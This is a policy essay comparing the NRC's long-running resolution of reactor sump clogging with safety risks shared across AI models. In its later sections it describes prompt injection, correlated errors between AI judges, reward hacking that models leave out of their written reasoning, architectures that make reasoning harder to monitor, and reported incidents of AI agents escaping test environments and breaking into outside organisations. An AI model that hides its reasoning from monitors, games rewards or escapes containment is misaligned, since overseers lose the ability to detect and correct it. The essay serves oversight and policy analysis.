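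In June 2003 the NRC asked plant owners to confirm that they complied with the existing rule on emergency cooling, or to describe how they were reducing the risk while they checked. All the owners described temporary measures and actions that operators might take. Because plants already had to meet the long-term cooling requirement that the AEC had adopted in 1973, the staff did not have to prove under the backfit rule that better screens were worth the cost. The staff could have made the same request in 1985 if it had considered the evidence strong enough.

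A generic letter in September 2004 required owners to evaluate their sumps and say when they would finish. By September 2005 all the owners had replied, and they promised to change the strainers at all but three plants, where the strainers had already been changed within the previous five years.

That same month the NRC warned owners that chemicals in the sump water could react after an accident and form solids that lodge in a mat of fibre and greatly increase its resistance to flow. The agency and the industry had found this in a series of tests, ending in August 2005, that simulated the water. In January 2006 the NRC reported more results, on water that contained both phosphate and calcium. Many plants store trisodium phosphate in the containment to keep the sump water from becoming too acidic, and some kinds of insulation release calcium, so the stored phosphate could help to block the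 screens.

Owners learned this just after they had promised new strainers, and they could not be sure how large the strainers needed to be. Inspectors visited plants to check the changes, mostly in 2007 and 2008, and owners sent their evaluations in 2008 and 2009. The staff needed more information from most owners.

Some owners had relied on a manufacturer's tests to argue that an accident would produce less debris. The staff rejected these tests in March 2010 because they did not support that claim. The industry completed new tests in 2011, and the staff generally accepted the new method. But nobody formally submitted it for approval, so any owner who wanted to use it would have to defend it separately.

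### The argument about risk

In April 2010 industry representatives told the commissioners that the work already done had removed the safety concern. To close the issue, they proposed letting owners assume, for the sumps, that someone would detect a leak before a large pipe broke. One of the agency's general design criteria already allows engineers to assume this for certain purposes. Owners would then not have to plan for the breaks that produced the most debris.

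The staff refused the industry's proposal because it still considered the risk relatively high at plants with a lot of fibrous insulation whose owners had not shown that their sumps would work. Its position also followed from the emergency cooling hearing, which had excluded any argument about how likely a break was. The proposal would have allowed that argument for one part of the cooling system.

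But the industry had a serious argument about the size of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 reactor-years. Sixty-nine reactors over the 18 years from 2001 to 2019 amount to 1,242 reactor-years, so the chance of even one break in that time would be a little over 1 percent. The screens would not have failed after every break, and after 2003 operators had prepared for such a failure. Smaller leaks could also create debris, but if the risk was about this low, the agency could reasonably let plants run while it worked on the problem. It also had to consider the harm from rushing, because removing old insulation exposes workers to radiation.

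In July 2012 the staff proposed three ways to close the issue, and the commissioners approved all of them that December. Owners still had to show that they met the emergency cooling rule.

| Option | How an owner could make the case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use approved models and tests to show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core | The NRC closed the issue for 19 reactors, the last of them in May 2016 |
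| 2a | Take temporary measures while the industry tested whether the core could tolerate more fibre | Many plants settled the question of strainers but not that of debris inside the vessel |
| 2b | Take temporary measures and estimate the probability that debris would block the strainer or the core | The NRC approved the South Texas plant as the pilot, and several owners planned to follow it |
| 3 | Use approved models for the strainer and a risk estimate for the core | Point Beach chose this and then changed to Option 2 |

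Option 1 allows less than 3 kilograms of fibre in the core of a large pressurised-water reactor with 193 fuel assemblies. By comparison, the steam at Barsebäck dislodged roughly 200 kilograms of insulation. Most of that never got near a pump, and a strainer stops most of the insulation that does. Even so, an owner with a lot of fibrous insulation in the containment had good reason to prefer one of the other options.

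Option 2b gave the industry part of what it had asked for in 2010. An owner could now count the low probability of a large break, but only within a full estimate that the staff would review. This was better than excluding large breaks, because the owner also had to estimate how the debris would behave.

### Closure in 2019

In July 2019 the reactor office reported that all the affected owners had done enough to prevent blocked strainers, mainly by installing larger ones. It said the problem was no longer a safety concern, and the research office closed Generic Safety Issue 191.

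The agency's record of the issue still shows unfinished work at individual plants. The NRC had issued only partial closure letters for North Anna, Millstone, Comanche Peak and others, because the question of debris inside the vessel was unresolved. Closing the generic issue was defensible, since it had been about the strainers and the remaining work could proceed plant by plant. But once again an official document listed a problem as closed while owners had more to do, and the generic status did not show whether a particular plant had finished.

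Some reactors left the programme because their owners closed them. Before Fort Calhoun in Nebraska shut down in October 2016, the NRC told its owner that it need not do anything more about debris. That was sensible, because a closed reactor cannot have the accident. But a plant's remaining life is hard to predict. The same record lists Diablo Canyon in California among expected closures, with licences due to expire in 2024 and 2025. By September 2025, the NRC had finished its safety evaluation for an extension.

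Critics such as the Project on Government Oversight had been complaining about this kind of delay for years. The history of the sumps partly supports the complaint. Forty-seven years passed between the committee's first list and the closure of Issue 191, but researchers spent some of that time discovering things nobody knew in 1972, such as the reaction between phosphate and calcium. An order in 1985 to replace every screen might have produced screens that were still too small.

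The 18-year delay between the 1985 resolution and the 2003 request is harder to defend. The staff already knew that debris could block a sump. The amount of debris depended on each plant's insulation and layout, yet the staff closed the issue without requiring existing plants to check whether they had the problem. Such checks would probably have missed the chemical effects, but they would have identified the plants with the most fibrous insulation, and the owners could have replaced it gradually during ordinary maintenance.

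### An empty list

The NRC told Congress in its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* that it had no generic reactor issues in its programme between April and September 2025. In January 1978 it had reported 133.

Some of this decline is real progress. American reactors have run for decades, and engineers have corrected many of the faults that troubled the first large plants. But the number also depends on what the agency counts. It no longer includes research projects and minor tasks, as it did in 1978, and since 1999 it has kept only issues it considers highly significant. Plants may therefore share smaller problems even when the list is empty.

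The agency handles many smaller questions one plant at a time. It has a process for setting aside issues of very low safety significance when it is unclear whether they fall within a plant's licence. In May 2025 it extended this process to cases in which it is unclear whether the plant has met a requirement. This saves effort, and the decision is usually easy to justify for one plant. But if 50 plants have the same fault, the combined risk is 50 times as large, and someone has to notice that the cases are alike before the agency can count them together. The old formula included the number of plants as N.

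### The committee after Executive Order 14300

For most of its history, the committee could write about such patterns without being asked. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. Section 4(b) requires the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" (govinfo, 2025). The committee's reviews of permits and licences must focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

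Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told GovExec (2025) that this was counterintuitive. The committee had added members with new expertise because companies were proposing reactors with unfamiliar technology, and it would now have to lose some of them. The order tells the committee to concentrate on novel designs, but with fewer members it may be less able to do so.

The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee's minimum duties as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The commissioners may refer other work to the committee. The document also quotes the law, which requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors. The minimum duties do not include existing reactors, although all the plants with doubtful sumps were existing reactors when the committee considered them in 2001.

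The order gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its rules. In March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions" for publication on 30 June. The agency dropped the word "rescission" from the title and published the rule on 17 November, six days before the deadline.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most" and help the agency make timely decisions. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, also supported it. Both statements come from the agency's announcement, which Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reprints.

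*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) explains that the rule would take the committee out of most licence renewals. Gayed, an investment writer who welcomes the change, counts 85 expected renewals and a saving of 87.5 review hours on each, or about 7,400 hours in all. The rule would also end the committee's three-yearly review of the agency's safety research, saving 73,100 hours, roughly nine-tenths of the total. By this measure, the larger change concerns the research that generic issues depend on, although Gayed presents the renewals as the important bottleneck.

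There is a reasonable case for ending the committee's routine reviews of licence renewals. Congress never required them, the staff has already checked how each plant manages ageing, and most applications raise nothing new. But some generic problems get worse as plants age. In 2025 the staff finished its safety evaluations for extending the licences of Dresden 2 and 3 and the three Browns Ferry reactors. Dresden 2 led the committee to write about pressure vessels in 1965, and neutrons have been damaging the steel of its vessel since it started. The NRC now has rules on brittle vessels that it lacked in 1965, and the commissioners could still refer an unusual renewal to the committee.

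Gayed reports that the rule would also end the committee's power to begin generic reviews without the commissioners' approval. Existing regulations require the agency to respond within 90 days when the committee recommends a new rule. Reformers in 1961 and again after Three Mile Island wanted the committee to spend less time on individual reactors. The new rule would instead keep the legally required reviews of individual reactors and reduce the committee's freedom to choose broader subjects.

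Needing the commissioners' approval to begin work might not have mattered for the sumps, since the staff raised that issue itself and consulted the committee. But it would have mattered in 1965 and 1966, when the committee wrote letters on pressure vessels and melted cores, neither of which the AEC welcomed. The committee might not have written them if it had needed approval first.

The NRC published the change as a direct final rule, together with an identical proposal. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. If it receives such comments, the agency can continue with the proposal instead.

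## Safety problems shared by many AI models

The reactor committee could call a problem generic because engineers usually knew which plants had the same pumps, steel or relays. It is harder to know what AI models have in common. Their developers seem to train them on much of the same text and with many of the same methods, but seldom publish the details. So an outsider who finds the same fault in two companies' models often cannot tell whether it has the same cause.

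### A test for a shared AI risk

A safety problem is a shared AI risk if it has the same cause in models from several developers and no single developer can resolve it through its own review.

The cause of a problem determines whether one remedy could work for every model that has it. Suppose two companies' models both give bad medical advice, one because its training data are out of date and the other because its developer trained it to agree with users. The faults look alike, but each company needs a different remedy.

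Some shared problems need only ordinary review, as with the ejected control rods at Connecticut Yankee. For example, an AI developer that finds a bug in widely used software can fix it and tell other developers.

A review may be unable to settle a problem because the evidence is in other companies' models or because nobody knows the remedy. A developer may also know the remedy but fear losing business if it acts alone. Correlated errors, prompt injection and misleading written reasoning involve these difficulties to different degrees, and none of the three passes the test without qualification.

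### Correlated errors

Developers often use one AI model to check another. The checking model may grade the other model's answers, or monitor its actions and raise an alarm. This works best if the two models make different mistakes.

Suppose each model fails in 10 percent of cases. The chance that both fail in the same case is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed)

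If two models each fail in 10 percent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. If the second model instead fails in 60 percent of the cases where the first one fails, both fail in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent of cases, and the second catches only 40 percent of the first one's failures instead of 90 percent. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because each is still right 90 percent of the time. This is a common-mode failure, like that of the shutdown relays at Kahl, which had all passed their tests.

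*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

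On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses among them would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random guesses would have.

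The Helm figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often one fails when the other does, so it cannot replace the 60 percent in the calculation of joint failures. It matters because a developer who compares two models' answers can notice a mistake only when the answers differ. If both models fail in 6 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those, they would agree on a wrong answer in 3.6 percent of all cases. Two independent models, choosing at random among three wrong options, would do so in only a third of 1 percent.

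Using models from different companies reduced shared errors less than one might hope. On Helm, a shared developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer had a larger effect than this difference in accuracy, but more accurate models still agreed more on their errors. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

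Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant would have about a 0.3 percent chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 percent got no interview. This comparison overstates the harm from shared mistakes, because all the firms were filling the same job and good recruiters would also agree to reject some people. The researchers found that the models departed from human ratings in similar ways, but if the human rater was too generous or too harsh to an applicant, all the models would appear to err in the same direction.

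Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether models' mistakes become more alike as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for this. They built on one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

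Two models agree, in the sense used here, when both are right or both are wrong. If they are independent and each is right 90 percent of the time, they should agree on 82 percent of questions, with both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If two equally accurate models are instead both wrong on 6 percent of questions, they are both right on 86 percent and agree on 92 percent. Then k = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from independent models and 1 means that the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

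They applied it to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that a company's own family of models would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

In another experiment, nine models marked written answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model, made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

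It is less certain that these errors have one cause. Some questions have an especially tempting wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key would make several good models look wrong together. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to guarantee more varied errors. These findings are consistent with similar training producing similar errors, but the researchers did not establish that it does. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions. Two models that make the same mistake about chemistry will not necessarily overlook the same dangerous action.

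Correlated errors therefore meet two conditions of the test, but it is unclear whether they meet the requirement of a single cause. A developer cannot learn from testing only its own model whether another company's model would make a good independent check. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish results for each question, not just total scores, so that others can compare models' errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers, which would limit the damage from correlated errors. Making a model less similar to others without weakening it is still a research problem.

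### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. If the model can only write a summary, the result may be a bad summary. But companies increasingly use models as agents that can send messages, change files or spend money, and someone may get such an agent to act against its user just by supplying a document.

Current language models can follow instructions that appear in a document because they receive all their input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the document's contents, and the model uses all of it to predict what should come next. Developers can mark the different parts and train the model to give some of them priority. But this training only makes the right behaviour more likely, because the document still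 enters the same sequence as the rules.

In December 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, warned against treating prompt injection as a familiar software bug. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which a program treats text from a visitor as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. The NCSC explained that a language model does not distinguish between the two, and that "there is only ever 'next token'" (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*). It thought it very possible that nobody would ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection.

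The NCSC prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to do something the program has permission to do but the outsider does not. Developers can try to detect hidden instructions, label the data for the model, or train it to prioritize the real instructions. The NCSC considers this an active area of research, but says these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

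A low failure rate may not be enough to protect a model from repeated attacks. Suppose training reduces the success rate of hidden instructions to one in 1,000 attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one attempt may resist many similar ones, which would lower that chance, but an attacker can also learn from failures, which would raise it.

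A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic that the NRC staff used on shutdown systems. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of hidden text that the testers thought to include.

A developer with a well-trained model might object that this is a matter of individual quality. Some models may well resist attacks much better than others, and buyers should want to know which. The harm also depends heavily on what a company lets its agent do, which the model's developer may not control. An agent that reads public web pages but has no access to private files can leak little. The NCSC's advice partly supports this objection. The agency tells organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's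 *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, it added that language models may not suit systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

These are good reasons to review every model and every product, but the underlying cause is the same in all of them. Prompt injection is the clearest shared risk of the three because it comes from one design feature, which a model still has even if it scores well on tests. Companies already know how to limit the damage, mainly by giving agents fewer permissions. Removing the cause probably requires research into a different way of building the models or the systems around them. CIR Magazine's *Firms warned over AI vulnerability misunderstanding* reports the NCSC's forecast that data breaches from prompt injection could exceed those that SQL injection caused in the 2010s.

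### Written reasoning that stops reflecting what a model does

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It sometimes shows that a model is following hidden instructions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. A developer can have another model read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Korbak's co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, although they wrote as individuals.

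They gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning is often informative. Models may tend to reason in writing even when they do not need to, and on hard problems they may have to.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which cannot do a very long calculation without writing tokens along the way. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed the result of a late layer back to the start, the model has to write a token and read it again. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can do 100 steps of reasoning in sequence for each token, and a problem needs 10,000. The model must then write at least 100 tokens to solve it.

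Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. A harmful action may not need much reasoning, and a model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down. It could also come to use words in ways people do not understand. So a suspicious note is useful evidence of a problem, but an innocent one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Training can make the notes less informative. Developers often train models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes learn to earn the reward through unintended shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking. If a developer also penalises a model for writing about shortcuts in its notes, the model may stop taking them or may only stop mentioning them.

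*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

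Suppose the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 percent rise applies directly to that number. About 11 of the 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while a monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the part of the system applying the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

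A direct penalty may not be the only cause. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained openly available models on programming tasks. When they used a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that this setting kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, even as the solutions changed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only* lists the models in the study as Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, which come from different developers.

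These could reasonably be considered separate faults. Google's accident and the KL penalty are different training decisions, and a developer can reverse either one without asking anybody else. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a test of this control than any current model, and that Gemini models generally scored higher than OpenAI's. A model with more control could more easily leave something out of its reasoning if its training gave it a reason to.

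The same comparison shows a weakness in per-model review. The test Cheng cites did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so no reviewer could have used it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such measurements and use them when deciding whether to release a model. They also suggest that developers return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less informative during training.

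Review could also make the problem worse. If a reviewer rejects models whose reasoning looks bad, a developer has an incentive to train the next one until its reasoning looks good. Korbak and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a developer uses the reasoning to find faults in its training and fixes them over many runs. Each fix may be sensible, but together they may favour models in whose reasoning a monitor finds nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues accept that some training on the reasoning might make models safer, so they do not call for an absolute ban, but they want developers to weigh how much of their ability to monitor the model they would lose.

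This problem comes closest of the three to having a known fix, at least when it is caused by a penalty on the reasoning. A developer acting alone can hide the reasoning from whatever calculates the reward, though indirect pressure on the reasoning may remain.

A change in architecture is harder to deal with because it could make models cheaper and better but also harder to monitor. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used a technique that would reveal less of the model's thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. In the earlier illustration, a model that could do 10,000 steps per token would not need to write down any intermediate results.

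OpenAI said it had not gone nearly that far. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At twice the depth, the model in the illustration would still have to write 50 tokens, down from 100. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

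*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. They feared that OpenAI had set a precedent that rivals would follow and extend until nobody could read their models' reasoning. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading those models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

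Solving this part of the problem depends on developers acting alike. A company that limits the depth of its models to keep their reasoning readable may have to spend more on computing than a rival that does not. Its own review can show that a model's reasoning is still informative, but not whether the company can afford to keep it that way in the next model. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Pachocki said he wanted to avoid a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques.

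## Handling shared AI risks outside the review of each model

A developer that keeps its own models' reasoning readable cannot make its rivals do the same, and it cannot inspect their models for a fault it has found in its own. Governments and companies have set up several arrangements that cover more than one developer, mostly to test dangerous models or exchange warnings. Some of these arrangements could also handle shared risks.

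The reactor committee's experience suggests six questions to ask about each one: who can raise an issue, who must answer, who pays for the research, what applies in the meantime, who declares the issue resolved, and whether models already released must change. The committee had a good answer to the first, since it could list any concern it had put in a letter, but much weaker answers to the others.

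### The European scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts is the body that most resembles the reactor committee. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides for the panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office and alert it to possible systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The Commission uses this office to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties under the Act.

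The panel has 60 members, four times the reactor committee's maximum. According to the European Commission, they serve renewable two-year terms and most work in universities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI developer. They can start preparing a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without waiting for a request. The reactor committee would lose that freedom under the American rule of November 2026. Sending an alert requires a simple majority of the panel, or at least 31 members.

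The law's wording suits a fault in one model better than a fault in many. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that "a general-purpose AI model" poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must give the contact point of the model's provider, the company that puts it on the market. For prompt injection, the panel could probably name several providers in one alert or send several alerts, since the article does not clearly rule out either. Correlated errors are harder to report this way because two models may each be acceptable alone but dangerous when one checks the other, so it is unclear which model the alert should name.

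The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks of receiving it in full. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has that information. It then decides whether to use its powers or close the alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert. A closed alert could therefore mean that the risk was small, that the evidence was weak or that the office lacked time. The reactor committee's word "resolved" was similarly ambiguous, but the committee named the document or decision that had closed each item.

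The panel can also give general advice on how to evaluate models, which its secretariat must normally publish. Such advice might suit a shared risk better than an alert, but the regulation sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer it. The reactor committee's general letters of the 1960s also carried no deadline for a reply.

Lack of pay could discourage members from starting alerts on their own initiative. The Commission pays members to lead a task as rapporteur or contribute to one, but only if the AI Office requested the task. It can reimburse travel for other panel business, but the regulation gives the panel no research budget of its own. Members who suspect that problems in five companies' models have a common cause may have to investigate unpaid, alongside their ordinary jobs.

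Evidence from inside the companies is also hard to get. A rapporteur who wants a developer's documents needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office must find the request necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may then see the documents. An alert needs the approval of 31 members, so if it depended on these documents, at least 28 of them would have to trust their colleagues' account. The secrecy protects companies with real trade secrets. Under these rules, three independent experts could also compare private evidence from several developers, which no developer can do.

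### The same questions to several companies

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained full powers to investigate developers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

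The AI Office moved faster once it had its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. These channels let many more people report a problem, although only the panel can issue a qualified alert.

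Two incidents that summer raised something like a generic issue for the panel. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control, are hard to monitor, or improve themselves.

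The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no qualified alert.

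These requests resemble the NRC's 2003 request about sump screens, in which it asked every owner of a pressurised-water reactor the same question. If the companies' answers were comparable, the AI Office could learn whether the two escapes had a common cause or only looked alike, which neither company could find out alone. Both escapes might have come from weak test environments, for example, or from training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles.

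The law may not reach this far. The AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers models still in testing, Constantin reports. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of how the rules are enforced. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers need to study dangerous behaviour before a product exists. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have to wait for a release to act on a fault that has already harmed outsiders. Developers could probably correct many such faults more cheaply during training.

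### The code of practice and developers' own frameworks

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in another way.

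The signatories have a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its third meeting covered how to forecast dangerous capabilities and recognise harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on people's actual use of models could supplement pre-release tests (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). So competitors already meet a regulator to discuss shared problems, but the taskforce exists to help companies apply the code consistently, not to track open technical questions until someone answers them.

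A developer might reply that its own safety framework is enough, because it knows its models best, can test them daily and can correct a hosted model without asking anyone. The code also requires it to put people in charge of each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

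This is a good system for handling a fault in one company's model, and better than what many reactor owners had in the 1960s. But all four jobs are inside one company. The person responsible for the risk of prompt injection at Google has no authority over OpenAI's models and no duty to find out whether both companies' defences fail against the same attack. Similarly, Google published what happened when it accidentally penalised its model's reasoning, so other developers could check their own training, but nobody had the job of asking them whether they did.

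Three advocacy groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Even honest declarations would be hard to compare if each company ran different tests.

### What Europe can require of a released model

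The Commission has stronger powers over models in use than the reactor committee ever had over plants. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows it to ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

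The AI Office can first open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the EU a clear way to end a case, and it is better than a list entry alone because the provider has to do what it promised.

However, the Commission would close the case one provider at a time. Suppose six companies' models have the same fault and five of the companies make binding commitments. The Commission could close those five cases while the sixth company's model stayed in use, and nobody would have to state whether the common cause had been removed. Companies might also promise different remedies, some of which may not work. The NRC avoided this with emergency cooling by writing one rule for every plant, but a regulator has to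 know what to require before it can write such a rule.

While the Commission decides, the model normally stays on sale under existing duties. That is reasonable for a minor or doubtful risk, but for a serious one the AI Office would need to agree on temporary limits with each provider or use its power to restrict the model.

### American and British testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It works with American developers through voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

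This comparison was useful because the center gave several companies' models the same test. It also supports the view that developers can do a lot about prompt injection on their own, since some clearly did better than others. But it only measured how much the models differed in their vulnerability and did not address the cause they share. The center also could not order DeepSeek or anyone else to change a model.

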